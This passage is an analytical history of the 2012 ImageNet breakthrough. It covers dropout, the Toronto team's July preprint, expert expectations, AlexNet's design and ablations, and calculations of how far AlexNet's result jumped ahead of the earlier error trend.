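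Dropout also works as a form of averaging that takes less computation than the usual method of training each network separately. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible subsets, or about 10¹²³³, and each subset is in effect a different network. Training uses only a tiny fraction of them, usually for a single image each, but they all share the same weights, so training one also helps train the others.

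For a network with one hidden layer, halving the weights gives the exact geometric mean of all these networks' predictions, up to normalization. Each subset m gives category c a score s_c(m), and the probability of c is proportional to exp(s_c(m)). The geometric mean of these probabilities over all subsets is proportional to exp(the mean of s_c(m)), and the halved weights produce this mean score. In deeper networks the halving is an approximation, and *Understanding Dropout* later provided estimates and bounds for it. Hinton and colleagues found that in practice halving the weights did about as well as averaging many dropout networks.

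They also limited the length of the vector of weights entering each neuron. If an update pushed the vector past the limit, the program scaled all its weights down by the same factor. With a limit of 5, for instance, weights of 6 and 8 (length 10) would become 3 and 4. Because the weights could not grow too large, training could begin with very large steps and try a wider range of weights before settling on final values.

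### Results on six kinds of network

Hinton and colleagues tested dropout on digits, speech, photographs and news articles. The table leaves out ImageNet.

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, plain network | 160 mistakes (best published) | about 130, or 110 if pixels are also dropped | 19% or 31% |
| MNIST, pre-trained deep belief net | 118 mistakes | 92 mistakes | 22% |
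| MNIST, pre-trained deep Boltzmann machine, mean of five | 95 mistakes | 79 mistakes | 17% |
| TIMIT, recorded speech | 22.7% | 19.7% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 16.6% | 15.6% | 6% |
| Reuters news articles, 50 topics | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% |

Dropout helped in every test, but by widely varying amounts. Among the image tests, it helped least on CIFAR-10, the one most like ImageNet. The network for CIFAR-10 used dropout only in its last hidden layer, and its error of 15.6% was still well above the 11.2% that Cireşan's group had reached in February.

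The team used data from the 2010 ImageNet contest and reported only top-1 error. The contest's winner, an average of six models, had an error of 47.2%, and Sánchez and Perronnin's Fisher vectors had since lowered the record to 45.7%. The Toronto network's error was 48.6% without dropout, worse than both, and 42.4% with it. Training took about four days on a single GTX 580 with dropout and two days without it.

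Dropout may not account for the whole 6.2-point difference. In the main text, Hinton and colleagues described the network without dropout as having two fully connected layers after its five convolutional ones, but their technical appendix leaves those two layers out. If the appendix is right, the networks with and without dropout differed in size as well as in training method. The team also chose its designs by how well they performed with dropout on a separate validation set, and a different design might have done better without dropout.

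These objections affect the explanation of the record more than the record itself. The team held out the test photographs while choosing the design, and a single network beat the best Fisher-vector result by 3.3 points.

### What top-5 error did this imply?

To compare the result with the contest scores, a reader had to convert the 42.4% top-1 error into a top-5 error. The ratio of top-5 to top-1 error is the share of a program's wrong first guesses for which the next four guesses are wrong too. The natural method in July 2012 was to take this ratio from earlier systems and apply it to the new network.

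| System, scored on the 2010 photographs | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Ratio | 42.4% times the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC's team, 2010 | 47.2% | 28.2% | 0.597 | 25.3% |
| Sánchez and Perronnin, 2011 | 45.7% | 25.7% | 0.562 | 23.8% |
| AlexNet, conference abstract | 39.7% | 18.9% | 0.476 | 20.2% |
| AlexNet, final paper | 37.5% | 17.0% | 0.453 | 19.2% |

The two ratios available at the time give a top-5 error of about 24% to 25%, slightly better than the winning 25.8% in 2011 but no better than the 23.4% obtained by extending the contest's trend. A forecaster who read the preprint this way would have expected a neural network to win instead of Fisher vectors, but would barely have changed the expected score.

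AlexNet's later ratios suggest that this conversion overestimated the top-5 error. As top-1 error falls, more of the remaining mistakes seem to be near misses that the other four guesses correct. The July network's true top-5 error was therefore probably about 20% or 21%. Someone could have suspected this at the time, because the ratio had already fallen between 2010 and 2011. A straight line through those two systems gives 20.2% for a top-1 error of 42.4%. But this result depends heavily on the gap between their top-1 errors, and would have been about 17% if that gap had been 1 point instead of 1.5.

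A careful reader might also have noticed that the record came from one network, while the 2010 winner had averaged six models. Public results already showed that averaging had lowered the error of Cireşan's networks by 11% on handwritten digits and by 30% on CIFAR-10. Applied to a top-5 error of 24% to 25%, an 11% reduction gives 21% to 22% and a 30% reduction gives 17% to 18%.

A forecaster could therefore have used published numbers to predict an error close to 16.4%, but only by choosing the one of the two precedents with the larger reduction. When the Toronto team averaged five copies of AlexNet, the error fell by only 10%.

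Hinton and colleagues did not announce that they would enter the 2012 contest. An observer might have put the chance that they would enter at two in three, and their chance of winning if they did at three in four. Together, these estimates give a neural-network victory a probability of 50%, far higher than any earlier evidence justified. A winning error below 20% would have seemed less likely. If the observer gave it a one-in-four chance should the team enter, its overall probability was about 17%.

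### From the July network to AlexNet

| | Network in the July preprint | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in the five convolutional layers | 64, 256, 512, 512, 512 | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 |
| Fully connected layers before the output | two of 4,096 neurons | two of 4,096 neurons |
| Graphics cards | one GTX 580 | two GTX 580s |
| Training time for one network | about four days | five to six days |
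| Networks averaged | one | five, for the 16.4% entry |
| Top-1 error of one network, 2010 photographs | 42.4% | 37.5% |

The July network already had AlexNet's basic design. AlexNet had more filters in its first layer but fewer in its last three, so it was not simply a wider version. Filter counts alone do not determine which network was larger, because memory and arithmetic also depend on how many positions in the photograph each layer covers.

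The difference in computing is easier to measure. Training one AlexNet took 10 to 12 card-days, and training five would have taken 50 to 60. The July network took about four, so the contest entry used 12 to 15 times as much card time as the record in the preprint. A reader in July could have seen that four days on one consumer card was very little for a research group, and that a group could use much more.

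About four points of the gap between a forecast of 24% to 25% and the actual 16.4% came from the conversion. Improvements to the single network lowered its top-5 error on the 2010 photographs from an estimated 20% or 21% to 17.0%. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2% on the 2012 photographs, so the newer test was probably a little harder. Averaging the predictions of several networks removed the last 1.8 points.

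Some of these improvements may be older than the preprint. In the conference abstract, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 18.9% and described a network of 500,000 neurons, whereas the network in the final paper has 650,000. They did not mention the 2012 contest. NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, closed submissions on 1 June 2012 and collected final versions by 9 November. The abstract is probably the text that the team submitted in June, although the team could have revised it over the summer. If it dates from June, the team had reached 18.9% a month before it posted a preprint with a weaker result, and the only outsiders likely to have seen the better figure were the paper's reviewers.

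### Did anyone notice?

Someone who followed image recognition could easily have overlooked the preprint. Its primary listing was under neural and evolutionary computing, and neither its title nor its abstract mentions ImageNet. The abstract claims "new records for speech and object recognition", but a reader had to open the paper to learn which records.

Dropout itself got some attention. On 11 July, eight days after the preprint appeared, Hinton (2012) gave the talk *A computational principle that explains sex, the brain, and sparse coding* at a summer school on deep learning. The title refers to an analogy at the end of the preprint. According to one theory of evolution, sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work well only together, much as dropout does with neurons.

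Hinton gave a similar talk at Google. A blogger who shared the recording on 18 August, in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2012), was mainly interested in the brain and took from the talk that it is hard to build AI systems that even approximate what a brain does. The talk's abstract, which insideHPC reprinted in *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2015), concentrates on why neurons send randomly timed signals and on the function of sex.

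No known comment from before the contest singles out the 42.4% result. This is weak evidence that nobody noticed it, since researchers also discuss new results privately. The other leading 2012 teams may have seen the preprint even though they used Fisher vectors. They had under three months to respond, and would have needed a fast GPU program for convolutional networks and time to find good settings.

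A more explicit warning may have appeared just before the results. Hinton's free online course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* (2012) was due to start on 17 September, according to an unofficial copy of its listing. In the slides for the first lecture, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky wrote that Krizhevsky's network had a top-1 error below 40% and a top-5 error below 20% on ImageNet. They gave the best top-5 error in the 2010 contest as 25%, although the official figure was 28.2%.

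A student who saw these slides in September could have expected, without converting any figures, a winning error below 20% if the Toronto team entered. But the slides are undated, and they cite a journal article from November 2012. The lecturers may have known the article's publication date in advance, or they may have revised the slides after the contest. Unless the course began on time with these figures in it, the lowest ImageNet error the Toronto group had made public before 8 October was the 42.4% in the July preprint.

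## What researchers expected before and just after the result

Experts' opinions in 2012 might have given an outsider a warning that the published scores did not, because researchers know things that never reach a paper, such as which experiments failed. Only statements with a date are much use as evidence, since people who describe their expectations today already know who won. There is no known numerical forecast of the 2012 ImageNet error from before the contest, from either supporters or doubters of neural networks. The closest is a guess about CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs.

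### Karpathy's guess about CIFAR-10

Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, made the guess in a blog post, *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, which his blog's index dates to 27 April 2011. The best program was still the K-means one by Coates, Lee and Ng, with an accuracy of about 80%. According to Karpathy, using 1,600 typical patches instead of 4,000 lowered this to 77%. Replacing the clustering with patches picked at random from the training images gave 74%, and random patterns gave 70%. The learning step therefore added only three points over picking patches at random, which gave little support to the case for learned features.

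Karpathy then classified 400 images himself and got about 94% right. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 92% to 96%. He concluded that getting a program above 80% would be hard, but that 85% to 90% might be possible. His main reason was a shortage of data. Cats and dogs appear in so many poses, often with only the head visible, that he thought 50,000 training images could not cover everything in the test.

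| Date | Best accuracy or notable result on CIFAR-10 | Program |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | about 80% | Coates, Lee and Ng |
| Late 2011 | 82.0% | Coates and Ng |
| February 2012 | 88.8% | Cireşan and colleagues |
| Late 2012 | 89% | a four-layer network by Krizhevsky and colleagues |
| 2015 | 95% | leading entries on Kaggle, a contest website |

In 2015, Karpathy added a note calling his prediction "way off." He was wrong about the ceiling, and his claim that it would be "hard to go above 80%" looked doubtful within months. Programs took only ten months to get close to the top of his range, but they were still within it when AlexNet won, so the prediction would have looked fairly good in October 2012.

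Karpathy's guess also left more room for improvement than its tone suggests. A fall in CIFAR-10 error from 20% to between 10% and 15% is a reduction of 25% to 50%. The same reduction from ImageNet's 25.8% gives an error of 12.9% to 19.4%, and AlexNet's 16.4% is near the middle of that range. But Karpathy was describing a limit, without saying when it would be reached, and he said nothing about ImageNet. His argument about data would have made a reader more pessimistic about ImageNet, which had about 1,280 training photographs per category, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

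### A long way from understanding a photograph

The second dated statement came on 22 October 2012, nine days after the organizers released the full scores. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) argued that the field was very far from its goal. His example was a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To see why it is funny, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, work out that the foot adds to the reading, realize that the man doesn't know the foot is there, and understand that people worry about their weight.

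Karpathy mentioned the ImageNet contest, in which systems only had to name an object, as an example of how narrow the field's tests were. He did not mention the new record, perhaps because he had not heard of it or did not think it mattered for his argument. He doubted that more data and a few more training tricks would be enough, and he suspected that a computer might need years of experience in the physical world.

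It would be unfair to quote this post as an example of an expert failing to see what had just happened, because a program can halve its errors at naming objects and still not understand the joke. An expert can be right that a distant goal is far away and still be surprised by the next step toward it. Karpathy's answer in September to "how far away is computer vision?" would therefore have been the wrong basis for forecasting ImageNet results.

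Karpathy was also not a defender of hand-designed features. In *Feature Learning Escapades* (2014), he traced his later work on classifying videos with convolutional networks to an internship at Google in the summer of 2011. He knew the methods well, but their next success was still not obvious to him.

### Why many vision researchers doubted neural networks

Some of the doubt came from experience. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Yann LeCun's networks read handwriting well enough for banks to use them on checks in the 1990s. By one account, they read more than a tenth of all checks deposited in the United States at one point. But when LeCun and others tried larger and more complex images, the results were poor. Researchers who remembered this had reason to expect that success on digits would not carry over to photographs.

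Whether the failures of earlier networks were a guide to 2012 depended on why they had failed. If gradient descent could not train many layers from random weights, more data and faster computers would not help. If the networks had lacked enough labeled images and computing power, ImageNet and GPUs could change the outcome. In a prologue written about four years after the contest, Krizhevsky and colleagues blamed the shortage of data and computing power, and said many researchers had wrongly blamed gradient descent. By February 2012 there was already reason to doubt that gradient descent was at fault, because the Swiss group's deep networks had started from random weights and won. A skeptic who knew this could still have wondered whether 1.2 million photographs were enough.

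Other researchers had not examined for themselves whether neural networks worked. Pascal Fua, a computer vision researcher in Lausanne, told CVPR Daily in 2020 that when he was starting his doctorate, he heard that neural networks didn't work and that he should leave them alone. He did, so he knew very little about them in 2012, which he called "a major tsunami" for him.

If many people had formed their opinions this way, a poll of the field would have been misleading. Suppose each researcher is twice as likely to express doubt if networks will fail as if they will succeed. Ten skeptics who had studied the matter independently would multiply the odds of failure by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while ten who were all repeating the same old advice would only double them. An outsider could see that most vision researchers ignored neural networks, but not how many had their own reasons for doing so.

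### The dispute at CVPR in 2012

The best-known sign of this attitude is LeCun's 2012 protest to the organizers of CVPR, the leading conference in computer vision, about the conference's treatment of a neural-network paper from his group. Krizhevsky and colleagues later said that the conference rejected the paper because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

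The paper was probably *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), since LeCun was a coauthor and it appeared online that February. Scene parsing means labeling every pixel, for example as road or sky. The system learned its features, and Farabet and colleagues said it was faster than its competitors, labeling a 320-by-240-pixel image in under a second. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper that year, so publication did not depend on vision researchers changing their minds.

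The reviewers' stated objection was that the paper didn't teach anyone how vision works. A reviewer could object on those grounds and still believe that a learned system would be accurate. If that was their real reason, the rejection is weak evidence of what they thought a network would score on ImageNet. The summary of their objection also comes from people who had argued the other side and since won, so the reviewers might have put their case differently.

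CVPR also accepted some neural network research. Its 2012 conference included a paper by Schmidhuber's group on its record-setting convolutional networks (Schmidhuber, 2021, *2011*). That October, LeCun had a paper at the European conference in Florence where the ImageNet workshop took place. *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2012) discussed learned features for scene parsing, pedestrian detection and object classification. Someone who attended both conferences would have had plenty of chances to hear the case for neural networks.

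Researchers who expected vision reviewers to dislike neural networks had a reason to publish elsewhere or to work on speech, where the same methods were welcome. Large networks may therefore have been absent from the early ImageNet contests partly because researchers doubted they could publish such work. If so, an outsider who took the networks' absence as evidence that they performed badly would have been too pessimistic.

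In slides from June of that year, LeCun (2013) wrote that designing features was "the bread-and-butter" of much of the vision community, which created some resistance to learning them. This is plausible, because a researcher who had spent ten years improving features stood to lose from a program that made that work unnecessary. Advocates of neural networks had careers at stake too, so an outsider would have had to discount both sides' claims for self-interest.

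### Why the Toronto team tried ImageNet

The people who expected success mostly explained their reasons after the result. In Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough*, Sutskever recalled learning about ImageNet in 2011 and realizing that Krizhevsky's code could "solve" it, which he said was "highly non-obvious" at the time. The website A History of AI reports Hinton's joke that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, and Hinton got the Nobel Prize. Hinton received the prize in 2024, so he made the joke at least twelve years after the decision it describes.

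Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, was skeptical of neural networks. He recalls telling Hinton that vision researchers would believe in neural networks only if they saw results on the real-world data sets they used. Many of them regarded MNIST and CIFAR as toys. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped inspire AlexNet.

The accounts are compatible. Malik could have persuaded Hinton that a vision benchmark was necessary, while Sutskever saw that Krizhevsky's program made it possible to attempt ImageNet. But the conversation and the realization were both private, so outsiders could not have taken either as a warning. If Malik had published his challenge in 2011, readers would have known which result would change a leading skeptic's mind, but not how likely that result was.

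The team's decision to enter is better evidence of what it believed than its members' later memories, but it doesn't show that they were very confident. Entering took a graduate student's time and a few graphics cards, which was little to risk for a result that could change a field. If the team thought a win would be worth 20 times what it put in, any chance above 5% would have justified the attempt.

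People tend to forget this uncertainty once they know the result. A researcher who thought in 2011 that the idea had a one-in-five chance may sincerely remember, after it worked, that they knew it would. Interviewers also seek out the people whose projects succeeded. Suppose 20 groups each began a project that year with a one-in-five chance of a major success. About four would succeed, and readers would later hear from those four how promising the work had looked, but not from the other 16, who may have felt just as sure. Karpathy's post is valuable because he left his original guess in place when he added his correction.

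Some optimism can be dated to before the contest. In slides of 10 July 2010, LeCun (2010) complained that the machine-learning community "oscillates between defeatism and denial" while discussing whether computers could efficiently represent the functions that intelligent behavior requires. He then presented convolutional networks as a practical approach. In 2012 he, Hinton and Andrew Ng organized a summer school on deep learning, according to *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a notice from IPAM, the mathematics institute that hosted it. So anyone could have known that several prominent researchers believed in the approach.

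Advocates' belief in convolutional networks was poor evidence about when a breakthrough would come, because it was so steady. LeCun had worked on these networks since the 1980s. An advocate who predicted a breakthrough every year from 1989 to 2012 would have been right once in 24 years. To make a breakthrough in 2012 in particular seem more likely, an expert would have needed to offer new information, such as the error of a large network trained on ImageNet's photographs. Hinton and his coauthors reported such a result in July 2012, in their preprint on dropout.

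### First reactions in Florence

Malik attended the 12 October workshop where Krizhevsky's team presented its result. He remembers that the result impressed everyone but that people disagreed about how much it meant. By then the objection that a neural network could not win on real photographs no longer held, but he recalls three other objections.

One doubt was whether success at naming the main object in a photograph would extend to other tasks, such as detection. This was reasonable, because even AlexNet had no consistent lead on the ImageNet categories that were hardest to locate, and no network had yet beaten the part models on PASCAL.

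People also wondered whether the result was fragile and whether other groups could repeat it. There was already some evidence that it was not fragile. The winning entry averaged five networks, so the win did not depend on one lucky training run. The network in the July preprint had different numbers of filters and had also set a record. But the same few people had trained all of these networks with the same code. Much of the skill was in choosing settings, and only another laboratory could show that others could learn to do this.

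The third objection was that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. Take a network with a single weight w and the error

E(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.5.

This curve has two valleys, one with an error of 0.19 near w = −1.04 and one with an error of 0.79 near w = 0.96. If training starts at w = 2 and takes small steps, it ends in the valley with the higher error. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and nobody could prove that its training had avoided a similar outcome.

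This objection was weakest against the score itself. The organizers had measured AlexNet's error at 16.4% on photographs it had never seen, and that result stood whether or not better weights existed. If training had settled in a worse local minimum, the method could do better still. The lack of a guarantee was a stronger reason to worry that the result was fragile, since another team might start from different random weights and end up with a higher error.

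LeCun had no such reservations and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision," according to A History of AI. On 23 November, six weeks after the workshop, *The New York Times* ran a front-page article on deep learning that, IPAM noted, cited LeCun and mentioned Hinton and Ng. Malik says that both skeptics and believers went back to their laboratories to test the objections.

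## AlexNet's result against the earlier trend

The argument in Florence was about what AlexNet might lead to. Arithmetic can partly settle the separate question of how far its score departed from earlier progress, but the answer depends on which score is used. The Toronto team published several, for different numbers of networks and amounts of training data.

### From a photograph to five guesses

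AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights. As Krizhevsky and colleagues describe it, a photograph passes through them like this:

1. The program resizes the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, keeps the central square and subtracts the average value of each pixel in the training photographs. The network then receives a patch of 224 by 224 pixels from that square.
2. The first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide. They move four pixels at a time, which gives each filter a grid of 55 by 55 responses. Strictly, this needs a patch 227 pixels wide, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55, so the program may have added a border.
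3. Max-pooling over blocks of 3 by 3, two positions apart, shrinks the grid to 27 by 27.
4. The second layer applies 256 filters, each 5 positions wide, and another round of pooling leaves a grid of 13 by 13.
5. The third, fourth and fifth layers apply 384, 384 and 256 filters, each 3 positions wide, with no pooling in between. A last round of pooling leaves 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers.
6. Two layers of 4,096 neurons combine these numbers, and the final layer calculates a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

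The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If category i has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With only three categories, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The five most probable categories are the network's five guesses.

AlexNet's faster-training neurons are rectified linear units, which output max(0, x) for a total input x. Their slope is 1 for every positive input, so error signals do not shrink when passing back through them as they do with the older S-shaped functions. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered these units the most important of the network's unusual features, and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without these units.

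The split over two graphics cards came second in their ranking. Each card held half the filters. Filters in the third layer received input from both cards, but those in the second, fourth and fifth layers received it only from their own card, which limited how much data the cards had to exchange. As a side effect, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mostly to color in every training run, while those on the other responded little to it.

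A third feature, local response normalization, makes neurons with different filters at the same position compete. If aᵢ is the output of filter i, the normalized output is

bᵢ = aᵢ / (2 + 0.0001 × Σⱼ aⱼ²)^0.75,

where the sum covers filter i and its neighbors in the list of filters, five in all. An output of 100 becomes 44 if the neighbors' outputs are zero, but only 23 if one neighbor has an output of 200.

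### Making more of the training photographs

With 60 million weights, the network could easily have memorized its training photographs. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million training labels carried only about 12 million bits, or about a fifth of a bit per weight.

Another remedy, besides dropout, was to alter the photographs in ways that did not change the correct label. In training, the program cut a 224-pixel patch from a random position in the 256-pixel square and sometimes flipped it left to right. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, this multiplied the training set by 2,048 (32 horizontal positions × 32 vertical positions × 2), although the copies were very similar. The program also shifted the colors of each photograph at random, in the directions in which colors varied most across the training set, to imitate changes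 in lighting.

The alterations added almost no training time, because the CPU prepared the next batch while the graphics cards trained on the current one. Without the patches and reflections, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

At test time, the program took patches from the four corners and the center, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the network's probabilities over all ten.

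### What each part contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of several parts on the error, in percentage points:

| Part | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network on two cards instead of one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Local response normalization | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling blocks that overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random color shifts in training | over 1 | not reported |
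| Averaging over ten patches | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Keeping any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not reported |
| Averaging five networks | not reported | 1.8 |

The gain from the second card is probably an underestimate, because the smaller network was more than half as large as AlexNet. It had half as many filters in the first four layers, but its fifth layer had the same number and its fully connected layers were the same size.

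No part in the table explains the win. The five reported reductions in top-5 error total 5.8 points. Adding them to AlexNet's 16.4% error gives 22.2%, still 4 points lower than the runner-up's error. The sum is only a rough guide, because the team tested the parts separately and their effects may overlap. But it suggests that a plainer convolutional network, trained with dropout and altered photographs on the same data, would also have won.

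The table has no figures for the parts that probably mattered most. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported "substantial overfitting" without dropout and without the random patches, but not how much the error rose. They measured the effect of rectified linear units on training speed but not on error. The effect of depth is clearer, since removing one middle layer raised top-1 error by about 2 points, even though each holds only about 1% of the weights.

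Training the network also took some skill. The team adjusted the size of the gradient-descent steps by hand, starting with a learning rate of 0.01 and dividing it by ten whenever the error on the validation photographs stopped falling, which happened three times. They also shrank all the weights slightly at every step. Researchers normally do this to prevent memorization, but here it lowered the error on the training photographs as well.

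### Why 15.3% against 26.2% is the wrong comparison

The abstract of the AlexNet paper compares AlexNet's 15.3% error with the runner-up's 26.2%, although the two programs learned from different data. Many later accounts make the same comparison. Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*, a chapter in a book on AI, rounds the figures to 15% and 26%.

| Toronto's system | Training photographs | Top-5 error, 2012 |
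|---|---|---|
| One network | supplied | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | supplied | 16.4% |
| One network with a sixth convolutional layer | 15 million in 22,000 categories, then supplied | 16.6% |
| The five networks and two trained on the larger set | both | 15.3% |

In ImageNet's list of results, AlexNet's 15.3% entry is marked as using extra training data, while the runner-up's entries, from the University of Tokyo (ISI), are not. With only the supplied photographs, AlexNet's error was 16.42% against the runner-up's 26.17%, a lead of 9.75 points instead of the usual 10.9. The extra data did not account for all of the difference between AlexNet's two entries, since the better one also averaged seven networks instead of five.

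Comparing a single network's 18.2% error with ISI's 26.2% would favor ISI, because its program also combined several classifiers. The single network's error was still 8 points lower, so most of the lead came from the network and only 1.8 points came from averaging.

AlexNet's lead is more than 50 times its standard error, so the chance selection of test photographs affects only the order of the teams that finished below it. ISI's 99.9% interval overlaps with those of Oxford and XRCE, so a different team might have come second on other photographs, but the second-place error rate would still have been about 26% or 27%.

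ImageNet's *Challenge 2012 Analysis* reports that AlexNet was more accurate than ISI's program on nearly all 1,000 categories, so a few unusual categories cannot account for its lead either. AlexNet's largest leads were 52 percentage points, for weasels, and 39, for Great Danes. ISI's largest leads were only 6 points, or about six photographs per category, for fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chainlink fences.

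This also limits how much the new dog categories could have mattered. If AlexNet had beaten ISI by 39 points on all 120 breeds, dogs would have contributed 0.12 × 39 = 4.7 points to its overall lead. At least 5 points must therefore have come from other categories.

### AI Impacts' calculation

AI Impacts has tried to express the jump in years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if it clearly diverges from the earlier trend.

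Measuring jumps in years of progress allows comparison between technologies as different as ships and image classifiers, which have no other unit in common. The ten-year threshold excludes jumps that only bring forward the next few years' progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that were both large and robust among 37 technological trends. These trends are not a random sample. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group began by collecting about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, so the share of large jumps is probably higher than among technologies in general.

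AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in February 2020, found a jump of 3, 4 or 6 years of progress, depending on the scale. All three results come from only three data points, the lowest error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012.

On the raw scale, error fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. At the first year's rate, the second fall would have taken 9.4/2.4 = 3.9 years. It took one year, so the result came 2.9 years early.

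AI Impacts considered a straight-line trend in raw error unlikely, since going from 50% to 49% should be easier than halving an error of 2%. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that error falls by the same proportion each year. From 2010 to 2011, error fell from 28.2% to 25.8%, or log₂(28.2/25.8) = 0.128 halvings. From 2011 to 2012, it fell to AlexNet's 16.4%, or log₂(25.8/16.4) = 0.654 halvings. The second drop equals 5.1 years of progress at the earlier rate but took one year, so AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead of that trend.

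The third scale is the reciprocal of the error, or the average number of photographs per mistake. It rose from 3.55 to 3.88 in the first year and to 6.10 in the second. The second gain was 6.7 times the first, so at the first year's rate the result would have come 5.7 years later.

The general formula is

J = [g(e₂₀₁₂) − g(e₂₀₁₁)] / [g(e₂₀₁₁) − g(e₂₀₁₀)] − 1,

where e is the best error in each year and g is the scale. The three scales gave almost the same forecast for 2012, between 23.4% and 23.8%. They disagree about how long earlier progress would have taken to reach 16.4%. On the raw scale that would have happened at about the 2015 contest, on the logarithmic scale in 2016 and on the reciprocal scale in about 2018.

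All three results are below the ten-year threshold, but no program could have reached it on the raw scale. Even a program with no errors would have been only 25.8/2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years early, so it is hard to conclude much from AlexNet's failure to qualify on raw error. To count as a moderate discontinuity, a program needed an error of 9.7% or less on the logarithmic scale, or 13.3% or less on the reciprocal scale.

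AI Impacts acknowledged that the data were weak and called the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous." With only two earlier points, even a larger jump from AlexNet would have been hard to classify as robust.

### How easily the answer changes

The table repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices. Each figure is the number of years by which AlexNet came early.

| Errors compared | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
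|---|---|---|---|
| 28.2, 25.8, then 16.4 (AI Impacts) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Same trend, then 15.3 with extra training data | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Same trend, then 18.2 for one network | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| All on the 2010 photographs: 28.2, 25.7, then 17.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| The same, but then 18.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 16.4 against a line through 28.2, 25.8 and 26.2 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 16.4 |

Using AlexNet's extra-data score adds about 0.5 to 1.5 years to its lead over the earlier trend, but it is the wrong score to use because the trend's entries were trained only on the supplied photographs.

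Scoring every system on the 2010 photographs removes the effect of the changing categories. Sánchez and Perronnin's Fisher-vector system had an error of 25.7%. A single AlexNet had an error of 17.0% when its predictions were averaged over ten patches of each photograph, and 18.3% without that averaging. The conference abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues gives 18.9%, probably for an earlier version of the network. Using 18.9% instead of 17.0% changes the answer by a year or more.

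The size of the jump also depends on the dates used for each result. Sánchez and Perronnin published in mid-2011, less than a year after the first contest. If their result came nine months after the contest's and 15 months before AlexNet's, progress before AlexNet was faster than the rate used in the table, and the raw jump on the 2010 photographs falls from 2.5 years to 1.4.

### Adding the July preprint

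The drop in error came in two steps, the first of which was reported in the dropout preprint of July 2012. On the 2010 ImageNet photographs, the best published top-1 error fell from 47.2% in 2010 to 45.7% in 2011, 42.4% in the preprint and 37.5% with AlexNet.

At the original rate of 1.5 points a year, the July network's improvement would have taken 2.2 years, but it took about one. AlexNet's further improvement would have taken another 3.3 years, but it took about three months. The July result was therefore 1.2 years ahead of the trend, and AlexNet added 3.0 years to that lead, for a total of 4.2 years.

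AlexNet would have been less surprising to an observer who had taken the July result into account. The record had fallen by 3.3 points in the year before July. At that faster rate, the further 4.9-point drop to AlexNet's result would have taken about a year and a half, so AlexNet would have been only about 1.2 years early. But this rate comes from a change of method between two results, so there was little reason to expect it to continue.

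### When the earlier trend is nearly flat

The result is very different in the last row of the table, where the line is fitted to the best program using hand-designed features in each of the three years, including ISI's 26.2% in 2012. The error of these programs fell by an average of only 1.0 point a year, and the line gives 25.7% for 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% is 9.3 points lower, which makes it 9.3 years early on the raw scale. On the other two scales, it is early by more than the ten-year threshold.

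The number of years grows so much because the calculation divides by the rate of earlier progress. If error had fallen by r points between 2010 and 2011, the raw jump would be 9.4/r − 1 years:

| Fall from 2010 to 2011 | AlexNet's jump |
|---|---|
| 2.4 points (actual) | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 point | 8.4 years |
| 0.5 points | 17.8 years |
| 0.1 points | 93 years |
| none | no finite number |

AlexNet's score is 16.4% in every row. If error had been falling by 0.09 points a year, that score would count as a large discontinuity, worth more than a century of progress. An observer who looked only at the change from 25.8% in 2011 to 26.2% in 2012 would conclude that hand-designed features were getting worse and would never reach 16.4%.

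A small change in the 2010 score is enough to cross the threshold. If NEC's winning program had scored an error of 27.2% instead of 28.2%, AlexNet would have been ten years early on the reciprocal scale. The program combined six sets of features, and a seventh could easily have cut the error by that one point. A change of categories could have had the same effect, if the new categories in 2011 were on average about 3 points easier than those they replaced.

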